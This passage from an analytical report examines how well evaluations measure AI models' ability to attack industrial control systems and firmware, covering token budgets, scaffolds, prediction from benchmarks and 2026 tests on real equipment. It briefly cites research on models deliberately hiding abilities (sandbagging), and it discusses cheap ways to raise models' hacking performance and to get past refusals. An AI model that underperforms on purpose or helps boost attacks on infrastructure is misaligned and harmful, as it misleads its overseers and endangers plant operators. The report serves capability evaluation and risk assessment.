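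The conflict with AISI's results probably arises because the teams tested different models. AISI first described the exercise in July 2025. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, reported that extra budget had rarely changed results but began to do so with models released around November 2025. Those models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who had found a plateau in mid-2025 and kept the same budget cap would have been underestimating new models within months.

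It is less clear whether extra budget reveals new skill or just gives a model time to use the skill it has. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test of code-breaking, increased Mythos 5's time per task from two hours to sixteen, and the model's score on the first tier rose from 42 to 47 out of 49. The paper concludes that the extra time let the model build and run attacks but did not add "new cryptanalytic ability". This distinction is unimportant to the owner of a broken cipher, but it matters more for inferences about untested domains, because extra time will not teach a model a proprietary protocol unless the model can work it out by experiment.

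### Gains from scaffolds, prompts and further training

The number of tokens is the easiest part of elicitation to vary, but researchers were already studying other parts before today's models existed. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed published results on improvements such as tools, prompting methods and scaffolds, and estimated how much extra training computation would have produced each gain. Most gains were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The paper includes no new experiments, and its figures describe the models of that period.

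*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with a mid-sized open model on puzzles from a hacking competition for high school students. With its standard scaffold, the model solved 58% of the test puzzles in a single attempt. The researchers found that an attacker with no outside help and eight hours on one high-end chip, which cost less than $36, could improve this by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%. Part of the gain came from letting the model try more than once. The most effective method had the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure. Fine-tuning on only 33 of the model's own successful attempts also helped.

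Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, invited outsiders to elicit these capabilities by running AI tracks at two CTF competitions, with $7,500 in prizes. The best AI teams finished in the top 5% of a 400-team event and the top 10% of an 8,000-team event. These results show that motivated outsiders can get strong performance for little money, although a rank among human teams doesn't compare a model's performance before and after the added effort. Petrov and Volkov also think that some earlier evaluations "dramatically underestimated" models.

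Not every change to a scaffold matters. Seah and colleagues found no significant effect from rewording the prompt or removing individual tools. When they removed the tool for running Python programs, the models mostly ran Python through the command line instead, using many more tokens. In contrast, the substation tools that Keppler and colleagues built raised success by about 20 percentage points. This may be because a model can easily improvise a replacement for a common tool but not for software that handles an obscure industrial protocol. If so, results from ordinary CTFs will underestimate how much a good scaffold matters on industrial equipment.

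A model may also underperform on purpose. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared techniques for recovering abilities that models had been trained to hide behind a password, and found that fine-tuning worked best.

### No practice tasks in an untested domain

Evaluators improve elicitation by trying new prompts and scaffolds on practice tasks and keeping those that raise the score, before they run the real test. Wei and colleagues divided 90 puzzles from the same competition into 54 for practice and 36 for testing, so their fine-tuning result shows improvement on new puzzles of a familiar kind. They did not test whether the practice helped with anything else. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, describes current methods as "poorly transferable across models and tasks". A scaffold tuned on web puzzles may therefore work badly on firmware, and evaluators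 cannot check this without firmware tasks.

The same problem affects the choice of budget. Irregular's method, which AISI describes, divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success is high at small budgets, where few attempts succeed, then falls, and rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have little chance of succeeding. The low point is a sensible place to set the budget. An evaluator planning a first PLC test has no tasks from which to plot this curve and has to borrow a budget from another domain. METR (2026) suggests reporting the raw score if scores barely change with spending, and using a measure that accounts for spending if they rise steeply. Applying that rule also requires results from the domain.

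Evaluators also can't correct for the gap by applying the sevenfold increase from AISI's cyber suite to other fields. AISI found that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, and may help less where feedback is missing, delayed or noisy. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. Extra tokens might likewise achieve little on a controller that accepts a command without reporting what the machinery did. But the first scaffold anyone builds for a new domain is likely to be crude, which leaves more room for improvement. Both effects are plausible, and no general rule determines which is larger.

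Firmware and live industrial systems probably differ from each other as well. Wei and colleagues distinguish environments that an attacker can reset from those that keep the effects of earlier attempts. An attacker can analyse a copy of a program repeatedly from the same starting point. A network that locks accounts after failed logins allows much less repetition, so the attacker has to improve mostly beforehand, on practice material. Repeated attempts could therefore widen the gap considerably for someone studying a firmware file, but much less for someone connected to a running plant.

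### Matching the effort to the attacker

Some researchers argue that evaluators need only try hard enough to measure what the relevant attackers could get out of a model, and can ignore any ability beyond those attackers' reach. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines the goal as the performance that a motivated bad actor could reach with a comparable amount of effort. It calls going further "likely too conservative" and a poor use of resources. In their safety case, Goemans and colleagues likewise ask testers to match the attacker in the risk model. They accept limited elicitation when that attacker is unsophisticated and ask for state-of-the-art elicitation only in the most demanding cases.

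This argument also makes low-budget scores useful. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* points out that results at large budgets are informative about well-resourced actors, and those at small budgets about misuse by people with fewer resources. A horizon measured at 2.5 million tokens could therefore indicate what a casual attacker might achieve.

The principle is sound, but 2.5 million tokens is a poor match for almost any attacker. The least skilled attacker in the template by Goemans and colleagues has up to $1,000 to spend. AISI published the cost of a single range attempt with 100 million tokens, 40 times the cap, and $1,000 would pay for several of them with any of these models:

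| Model | Cost of one 100-million-token attempt | Attempts for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | 11 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | about $46 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | $1.19 | 840 |

The cheaper models are also weaker. On the corporate range, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Someone using a closed model such as Opus 4.6 would also have to get past its safeguards. But any of these attackers could afford more than 2.5 million tokens.

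Lack of skill is not much of an obstacle either. The gains from larger budgets in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* required "no specific technical sophistication" from the person running the model. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* says that coding agents anyone can download now write and run their own scripts, and that the remaining difficulty of installing one is "rapidly dropping". A novice in 2026 therefore starts with a scaffold that an evaluator in 2023 would have had to build. An elicitation standard based on what novices can do has to rise as products improve and prices fall, so a test that met the standard when a model came out may no longer meet it a year later.

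Attackers may also have more time than a test allows. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites figures from the security company Mandiant showing that about 42% of intrusions were detected within a week, but nearly 40% went undetected for more than a month. A patient attacker can wait for good conditions and learn from failed attempts. Ten separate attempts that each start from nothing do not measure this persistence, even if each has a large token budget.

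Companies don't always explain which attackers their testing effort is meant to match. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 50% on this criterion. The framework listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use as ways to avoid underestimating a model, but did not connect them to what any particular attacker would do. According to Google DeepMind's paper, how much effort is enough remains an open question, because there is always some way to improve a model's performance and no clear point at which to stop.

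In an untested domain, matching attackers may take more skill than the evaluator has. A professional testing team, with early access to the model and years of practice, should outdo most criminals, but that advantage comes from work on browsers, web servers and office networks. A control engineer with a grudge may have the plant's manuals, a spare controller to practise on and a good idea of which of the model's answers are wrong. A team that has never run a PLC task would be less skilled than that attacker, however well it had tuned its scaffold for CTFs.

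## Studies that predict scores on tasks a model has not taken

An evaluator with no tasks from a domain can try to predict a model's performance there from its scores on other tests. Goemans and colleagues suggested something similar for their safety case, and researchers who study benchmarks in general have made such predictions for several years. They find that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a single number for general ability captures much of the difference between models. But to predict a score in a new domain, an evaluator also needs to know how hard its tasks are, and can't learn that from the model's results elsewhere.

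### Ability and difficulty

Much of this research uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that makes it possible to compare students who took different exams. A common version of the formula is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(ability − difficulty)))

exp(*x*) means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. The AI model's ability and the task's difficulty are measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The slope, *a*, sets how quickly that chance changes with the difference between them. AISI's time-horizon curve is a special case in which difficulty is the logarithm of the time a human expert needs for the task.

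Suppose the slope *a* is 1 and a model has an ability of 2. On a task of difficulty 1, its chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. Now suppose the task involves a PLC and no model has tried it, so its difficulty could be anywhere from 0 to 4. The chance of success could then be anywhere from 88% down to 12%. If the slope is also unknown, the range is wider.

| Difficulty | Chance if *a* = 0.5 | Chance if *a* = 1 | Chance if *a* = 2 |
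|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 38% | 27% | 12% |
| 4 | 27% | 12% | 2% |

Measuring the model's ability more precisely would hardly help. If *a* is 1 and the evaluator knows only that the ability is between 1.8 and 2.2, the model's chance of success on a task of difficulty 1 is between 69% and 77%. That range is 8 percentage points wide, compared with 76 points when the difficulty is unknown.

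Researchers usually find the difficulty by giving the tasks to models of known ability. If a model with an ability of 2 solves 27% of a set of PLC tasks and the slope *a* is 1, the tasks have a difficulty of about 3. A model with an ability of 4 should then solve about 73% of them. Estimating the slope as well requires at least two models of different ability. A little testing on older models could therefore narrow the range a great deal, provided that performance on PLC tasks depends mainly on general ability.

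Epoch AI applies the formula to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, introduced in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The index combines results from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Two of its benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, but a model at 140 should do better on WeirdML, scoring 39% there and 25% on ARC-AGI.

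The index estimates both numbers from models' results on the benchmark, so it cannot predict scores on a firmware benchmark that nobody has run. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialized model may get a low index value despite being very capable in its own field. A low value would therefore be weak evidence that a model trained on industrial control software could not attack a PLC.

### How much benchmark scores have in common

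*AI Cartography* (2026), a paper on the structure of benchmark results, describes two extreme statistical models. In one, every benchmark measures an ability unrelated to the others, and in the other, a single ability explains everything that benchmark scores have in common. Actual results are much closer to the second.

Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models that took both. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

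Researchers also use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for the most variation between models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied it to 77 publicly available models and eight benchmarks. The first component, roughly an average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The next two emphasized reasoning and programming, and the three together accounted for about 97%.

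Work from 2026 has mostly found similar figures. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that the leading component accounts for 79% of the variation across twelve benchmarks and 96 model configurations, counting one model at two effort settings as two configurations. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for ten benchmarks and 156 models, using a related method. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks.

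These shares depend on which benchmarks the researchers include. Epoch AI analysed its own, more varied collection, which includes video questions and computer-use tasks, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, and found that the leading component accounted for only about half of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found a correlation of just 0.04 between a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge, but this could be chance, because it included pairs of tests even if only five models had taken both.

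The choice of models also affects how closely benchmarks appear to agree. If a comparison includes models from 2019 and 2025, the newer ones will win on almost any benchmark, so the benchmarks will appear to agree. Zhu found that release date explained about half of the variation in the leading factor. Adjusting all the scores for release date reduced that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range for this drop included no drop. According to Zhu, Kearns (2026) made a similar adjustment for model size on an older leaderboard in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

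Evaluators usually want to compare models released within a few months of each other, where the shared trend over time helps less. For example, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 came out weeks apart, and which model scored higher depended on the hacking test.

More fundamentally, a high correlation doesn't show how capable models are in an untested domain, because correlations describe the order of models and not the level of their scores. If every model scored between 1% and 5% on a firmware benchmark, in exactly the order of their general ability, the rank correlation would be 1. It would also be 1 if they all scored between 90% and 95% in the same order. Greater general ability is a good reason to expect a new model to do better than its predecessor on firmware, but it is a poor guide to whether either model is dangerous.

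### Forecasting future scores on a known test

Predictions have been most successful on benchmarks that weaker models had already taken. Ruan and colleagues tested whether results on simple question-and-answer benchmarks could predict how well models would work as agents, taking many actions in a row. On two collections of agent tasks, they set aside the top 10% of models, including GPT-4, and fitted curves to the weaker ones. The curves accurately predicted the scores of the models set aside, and programming scores contributed heavily to these predictions. Ruan and colleagues also published forecasts for other tasks before new models came out, and these were accurate for models released over the next four months.

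*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to the strongest models and to hacking. The method first uses release dates to predict future models' general ability, as measured by ratings from a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers. It then uses an S-shaped curve to convert the rating into a benchmark score. In a test on past results for 38 models, its typical error for the leading models was about 9.5 percentage points.

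They then ran 17 models on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs to fix) and Cybench (the CTF collection). They made one forecast from results with a simple scaffold and another that also used the best published results. For SWE-bench Verified in January 2026, the two forecasts were 54% and 87%, which shows how much a forecast depends on elicitation. The table gives the higher forecasts.

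| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Forecast date for reaching 90% (95% interval) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) | About 80% in early 2026, then 93% for Mythos Preview |
| Cybench | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) | Mythos Preview completed every task by April 2026 |

The software figures come from *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), a statement to a US House subcommittee by the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum. Meserole called the SWE-bench forecast "largely on point", which seems fair. The forecast was about 7 points too high for the start of the year, but the leading score passed 90% within weeks of the predicted date.

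The Cybench forecast was much less accurate. A curve through its two published points gives roughly 75% for April 2026, when Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had solved every task. That was eight months before the forecast's best guess for reaching 90%, and at the early edge of its 95% interval. Meserole argues that the latest capabilities follow a long-standing trend. He supports this by comparing the software forecast with its outcome, but mentions the Cybench result without comparing it with the forecast. He also cites the growing number of vulnerabilities that AI agents had found since 2024, which is better evidence for a trend in hacking but doesn't test a numerical forecast.

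Pimpale and colleagues had anticipated an underestimate. They noted that people had put far less effort into eliciting good performance on Cybench than on SWE-bench, and that their method didn't account for models that use more compute when answering. Their own runs stopped at 2 million tokens. Their predictions were therefore close for software but much too low for hacking.

Even a perfect forecast of this kind would not show how well models perform in untested domains. The curve that converts general ability into a Cybench score was fitted to models that had taken Cybench, whose results showed roughly how hard it was. Researchers cannot fit such a curve for firmware tasks that no model has tried. The method could still estimate next year's general ability, but it could not convert that estimate into a firmware score.

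### Predicting a withheld benchmark

Zhu's study is closer to the problem of a new domain because it predicts scores on one benchmark from scores on others. For each of four benchmarks of paid professional work and agent tasks, Zhu predicted models' scores from their results on the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of those results explained 77% of the variation between models, compared with 46% for release timing and scale. Three underlying factors explained 81%, but their advantage over the average disappeared with a different family of statistical methods that fitted the data less well.

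An average of other benchmarks is therefore a good guide by the standards of this field. The predictions were still typically off by about half a standard deviation, or about half the typical difference between a model and the group average.

Zhu's test was also easier than predicting an untested domain would be. Zhu fitted the prediction formula using four fifths of the models' scores on the target benchmark, then applied it to the remaining fifth of the models. The formula also used the models' scores on eleven other benchmarks, including the other three professional ones. Zhu calls leaving out all four professional benchmarks at once "the sharper test we did not run". A hacking equivalent of Zhu's test would be predicting a model's score on one industrial test when other models have taken it and the same model has taken three similar tests.

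#### Rating the questions

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, found a way to predict how models will do on a benchmark without using any model's results on it. Their method rates the text of each question on 18 scales, for demands such as logical reasoning, attention to detail and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale has a written guide that defines its levels, from 0 to "5+". GPT-4o used these guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of a panel of five people.

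The ratings help explain results that otherwise look contradictory. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026, the *Nature* version) describes a mid-sized model that scored 90.5%, 61.8%, 59.1% and 13.3% on four benchmarks that supposedly all test mathematical reasoning. The benchmark with the lowest score demanded much more reasoning than the one with the highest. Another required less reasoning than the model's score suggested, but a lot of scientific knowledge. Someone who knew only the 90.5% score and the label "reasoning" would have greatly overestimated how the model would do on the benchmark where it scored 13.3%.

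Zhou and colleagues ran 15 models on all the questions. For each model, they trained a program to predict from the ratings which questions the model would get right. They measured how often the program gave a question the model got right a higher chance of being answered correctly than a question the model got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

| What the program had not seen | Average for 15 models | GPT-4o | OpenAI o1 |
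|---|---|---|---|
| Individual questions | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

Predictions for entire new benchmarks were worse but still useful. The predicted chances of success still differed from actual success rates by only about 4 percentage points on average. A program that relied on the questions' vocabulary dropped to 0.48 on new benchmarks, no better than guessing, and a language model trained to make the predictions scored 0.69.

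The largest drop was for o1, the most accurate of the 15 models. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their collection had too few questions hard enough to challenge the strongest models, and too little variety to cover every combination of demands. Both problems would affect a prediction about firmware, because today's leading models are far stronger than o1 and a firmware task may combine demands that rarely occur together in ordinary exams.

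Someone could already rate PLC tasks on these scales, but the 20 benchmarks included no hacking, and few required a model to act, observe the result and adapt. One scale measures how unusual a question is, which might partly capture how obscure an industrial protocol is. No scale measures whether a device reports what happened after a command, although a model working on a PLC may depend heavily on that.

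### Using human effort to estimate difficulty

When a model has not been tested on a task, the time a person needs for it might be a rough measure of its difficulty. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) shows how well this works in different fields. METR took nine existing benchmarks, found or estimated how long people needed for the tasks, and calculated time horizons at a 50% success rate. It ran almost no new tests. For benchmarks that published only an overall score, it had to assume how steeply success fell as tasks got longer, so the individual estimates are rough.

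In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes. On tasks that involved using a computer through its screen or a web browser, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model that could manage a two-hour programming task would therefore have matched that reliability only on computer-use tasks lasting one to three minutes. Within several of these fields, the time a task took humans predicted its difficulty for models reasonably well, but tasks from different fields that took humans equally long were not equally difficult for models.

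Horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for software. If they double every four months, they take almost two years to grow fiftyfold, which matches METR's estimate of how far computer use was behind. Improvement in both fields fits the idea of a general ability, but using the software horizon to predict the computer-use horizon would have given a figure about 50 times too high. Self-driving improved more slowly, with Tesla's system taking about 20 months to double the equivalent measure.

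One missing skill may explain part of the gap. On one computer-use benchmark, the developers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. A model with good judgment could fail nearly every task because of a weakness that its programming scores didn't show. METR cautions that this may not explain the similar results on a web benchmark where models could read the page as text. For a PLC, the equivalent might be a poor tool for communicating with the device.

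Other proxies for difficulty have predicted models' success less well. The length of a video barely predicted whether models could answer questions about it. In a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. This surprised METR, because the jobs seemed similar to other programming tasks where the time humans needed was a good predictor. An industrial company's estimate of how long a job would take its engineers, or of how much it would pay for the job, may be just as unreliable, and someone would need to check it against models' results to find out.

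In a January note on the limits of its time horizons, METR (2026) repeated that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. Its example was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. The estimates are uncertain even within METR's own field of mostly software tasks, where Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

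### One ability or many investments

Researchers who rely on general ability can cite Zhu's results, in which a plain average of other scores accounted for most of the predictive accuracy. Pimpale and colleagues think it plausible that some underlying general capability strongly predicts many results. Epoch AI designed its index to capture such a factor. If an evaluator knows only that a new domain involves text and reasoning, a model's general ability is probably the best starting point for a prediction.

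There is disagreement about why benchmark scores rise together, and Epoch AI's essay on "Claudiness" describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Scores would still rise together in this world, because customers want all of these abilities and developers improve them at the same time.

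The same question arose about whether Opus 5's hacking skill reflects a general ability or training on particular tasks. If the ability is general, a model that set a record on browser exploits would probably also be better at attacking programmable logic controllers (PLCs), even if its developer had never thought about them. If it depends on particular training, the model would be better at attacking PLCs only if the developer had added relevant training, perhaps because factories wanted help programming their equipment.

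Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent explanation. After removing the leading component from its data, it found a smaller component associated with strong results on agent tasks and weaker results on vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. This fits Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents and suggests that the investment did not make Claude equally good at mathematics. Epoch AI says the component was only borderline significant. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialized training data stronger evidence, but notes that such training might also carry over well to other tasks.

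Critics of the general-ability view also argue that benchmarks are too similar to represent the full range of work. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its 75% figure partly as evidence of a weakness in current testing, because it suggests that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Zhou and colleagues object that such factors depend on which models and benchmarks are sampled, and so go out of date quickly.

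The way people choose benchmarks could make ability look more general than it is. METR says that developers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. The tasks also have to be easy to grade, and a laboratory can train on anything that software can grade. Fields that meet both conditions are likely to improve together. Tasks on a PLC connected to real machinery are harder to grade and slower to practise, so performance on them may not follow the same pattern. Epoch AI mentions a bias that could have the opposite effect, since benchmarks on which the best models do badly tend to attract attention.

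METR says on its page of current estimates that it still expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. This is compatible with a strong general factor, because models can rank in the same order in every field even if their horizons vary enormously between fields.

### No held-out test on firmware or industrial systems

To make progress on the dispute, Epoch AI proposed finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure its answers haven't leaked into training data, and checking whether scores correlate with models' general ability. But outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Firmware and industrial protocols would be reasonable candidates.

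No published study appears to have withheld firmware or OT tasks and then checked predictions against the results, so the error in predicting those scores from general ability is unknown. Zhu's twelve benchmarks include neither field, and the 20 that Zhou and colleagues used include no cybersecurity. METR's comparison of domains left out hacking but listed a benchmark of software vulnerabilities as a possible future experiment. Pimpale and colleagues forecast hacking scores, but only on CTFs that models had already attempted. Benchmarks such as CritBench now provide industrial scores that researchers could use to check predictions.

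## What later tests on industrial systems and firmware found

In September and October 2026, three companies that sell security services published tests of AI models on industrial systems. Forescout used a model to adapt an existing exploit from one PLC to another. Booz Allen ran AI agents against equipment in an isolated laboratory. Frenos asked models to plan attacks on systems such as the software that monitors water treatment. Each test gives some idea of how well mainstream hacking scores would have predicted industrial ones, though none was designed to check this.

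### What each test measured

Booz Allen's agents met every objective, Frenos's models had success rates from about 5% to about 90%, and Forescout's model needed an expert's constant help to get through a single device. These results differ largely because the models had to do different things. The table includes AISI's Cooling Tower range for comparison.

| Test (2026) | Task | Setting | Who did the work | Result |
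|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's Cooling Tower, May | Carry out an attack | Simulation | A model alone | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded |
| Forescout, September | Adapt an exploit and make it work | One real PLC | A model guided by an expert | It worked, but a later attempt to extend it ruined the PLC |
| Booz Allen, October | Carry out attacks | Real equipment in a laboratory | AI agents | All objectives met in eight scenarios |
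| Frenos, October | Plan attacks | Information about targets | Models in a simple scaffold | About 5% to about 90%, depending on the model |

To plan an attack, a model has to work out which steps would lead to the goal, and to carry it out, the model also has to take those steps and deal with whatever happens. A model with a high planning score can therefore still fail at execution, because a plan that looks right can fail on a detail that nobody wrote down. A model that plans badly in advance may still do well when it can try something, read the response and correct itself, which is how coding agents mostly work.

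Tests on real equipment provide evidence that simulations can't. If a real motor turns, the command undeniably affected the machinery, although turning a motor falls far short of disrupting a factory.

Human help matters most when judging who could repeat the result. If a model succeeds alone, anyone with access to it and a similar scaffold might succeed too. But when an expert helps, the result shows what the model and expert can do together, and a novice with the same model may fail.

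All three companies also have a commercial interest in the results, because they would probably gain customers if industrial operators became more worried about AI. That gives them a reason to choose scenarios that produce striking results and to publish those results. They have less reason to invent failures, so the low scores in Frenos's test and the difficulties Forescout described are probably the findings least affected by that interest.

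### Why "frontier" was a poor guide to Frenos's results

The Axios article *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models. In 2,520 of those tests, a model received information about potential targets and had to assemble a complete plan for reaching a particular objective. The table includes two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

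| Models | Share of attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| The three best | Roughly 90% |
| The strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Three others that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| The strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. If Frenos divided the 2,520 attempts evenly, each model made 252, and the usual 95% margin of error on any of these percentages is at most about 6 points. That margin covers only random variation across repeated attempts at Frenos's scenarios, and a different set of plants and objectives could shift every score.

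Sabin calls "top-tier frontier models" dangerously good at this work, which implies that the three best models were also frontier models. If so, Frenos tested at least six frontier models, three of which scored about 90% and three about 25%. Someone who knew only that a model was at the frontier could do no better than predict the average, about 57%, which would have been wrong by at least 25 points for all six.

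These results show that testing a single model can mislead. An evaluator who picked one of the six at random would have had an even chance of getting a low scorer, and might have reported that frontier models were poor at planning industrial attacks. If the evaluator had picked two, the chance that both were low scorers would still have been one in five.

#### Possible reasons for the gap

The spread is compatible with one general ability governing most of a model's performance, because models called "frontier" can differ in skill, and a small difference in skill can produce a large difference in complete plans. Small errors compound, as they do in multi-step exploits. If a plan needs ten decisions and one wrong decision spoils it, a model that gets each right 99% of the time succeeds in about 90% of attempts, and a model that gets each right 87% of the time succeeds in about 25%. The two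 would look fairly similar on single questions about industrial systems. Frenos also ran about 14,500 tests that were not complete plans. If those covered individual steps, they could show whether small differences at each step produced the spread, but Sabin gives no results for them.

Refusals could produce the same gap. Many commercial models decline to help plan a cyberattack, and Sabin doesn't mention whether Frenos tested versions without safeguards or how it counted refusals. A model that could plan as well as the best three, but declined three requests in four, would score about 22%, in the middle of the low group's range. A low score that might partly reflect refusals therefore can't support a claim that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

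The open-weight results make this explanation a little more plausible. The best foreign open-weight model outscored all three of the weaker frontier models, which would be surprising if the test measured only skill. A less capable model that rarely refuses can outscore a more capable one that often does. But the open-weight model may really have been better at industrial planning, perhaps because its training data contained more engineering material.

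The scaffold may also have contributed. Harry Thomas, Frenos's co-founder and chief technology officer, said that the setup was relatively simple and that "a more capable harness could have given these AI models more of an edge." The published scores therefore likely understate what the models could do. The amount may differ between models, because a simple setup would favor a model that performs well without good tools over one that depends on them.

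These explanations lead to different forecasts. If the low-scoring models lacked knowledge of industrial systems, they might need further training to improve. If they refused the tasks, someone who got around the safeguards could have the full ability immediately. If the scaffold limited their scores, an engineer might be able to improve them in a few days.

#### What the missing names prevent

Frenos did not disclose which models it tested, perhaps to avoid telling attackers which one to choose. That would be a reasonable concern, but it prevents the most useful comparison here. With the names, anyone could check whether the planning scores rank the models in the same order as their results on CTFs, cyber ranges or Epoch AI's general index. Even then, ten models would be a small sample. If the two rankings were unrelated, chance would still produce a rank correlation of at least about 0.65,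 positive or negative, roughly one time in twenty.

Readers also can't tell whether the low scorers were older models. Hacking scores rose so quickly in 2025 and 2026 that a year's difference in release date would make the spread unsurprising. It would be more surprising among three models released in the same month. No one can rerun the test on the same models either, or check whether a newer version of a low scorer has moved into the high group.

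Frenos's results show that some models in 2026 were very good at planning attacks on industrial systems, at least by Frenos's standard for a successful plan. This refutes any claim that no current model could plan such attacks. It is unknown whether mainstream scores would have identified the three models that did well.

### Eight successes on real equipment

Townsend reports that Booz Allen tested frontier models in an isolated OT laboratory, where the agents had to carry out attacks on industrial systems unfamiliar to them. The agents met every objective across eight scenarios, adapted when something blocked them, and moved physical equipment within minutes.

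In the most striking result, an agent that started from a compromise at the network's perimeter reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Because the perimeter was already compromised, the scenario didn't test how hard it would have been to break through. The stretch it did test, between the outer network and the controllers, is similar to the part of Cooling Tower where Mythos Preview got stuck in April. The two networks may have differed greatly in difficulty, so comparing the results doesn't measure how much models improved in six months.

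This speed matters for arguments that rely on detecting and stopping an attack. When Barrett and colleagues filled in the safety case template's branch on novel attacks, they assumed that a developer would detect such an attack within one day. An agent that needs 15 minutes to reach the controllers could finish the attack well before then.

#### How much eight out of eight proves

How much a perfect record shows depends on how many runs it includes. If the agents ran each of the eight scenarios once, and the scenarios are a fair sample of similar ones, the calculation used for AISI's six longest tasks gives a 95% lower bound of about 69% on the success rate. The record would then be good evidence that the agents succeed in at least two thirds of comparable cases.

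If researchers ran each scenario several times and counted its objective as met when any run succeeded, a much less reliable agent could have the same record. The table shows the chance of meeting all eight objectives for an agent that succeeds in only 30% of its runs.

| Runs allowed per scenario | Chance of meeting all eight objectives |
|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.01% |
| 3 | 3% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 80% |

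Similarly, if several models each attempted every scenario, together they could meet all the objectives without any single model meeting them all.

Under any of these assumptions, the successes are evidence of ability. Reaching a control network and moving machinery are two abilities that no browser test measures. Developers of comparable models can no longer argue that attacks like those in the laboratory are too specialized for their models. They could still argue that a working plant, with its operators and physical process, is harder to attack.

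#### Whether office-network scores would have predicted it

By October, several models had taken over AISI's simulated corporate network, which gave good reason to expect the agents to get through the ordinary computing part. For the industrial part, the best precedent was the newer Mythos Preview's three completed runs of Cooling Tower. A forecast based on general ability would have been right that strong models would manage some of the scenarios, but nothing in the mainstream scores indicated that they would manage all eight.

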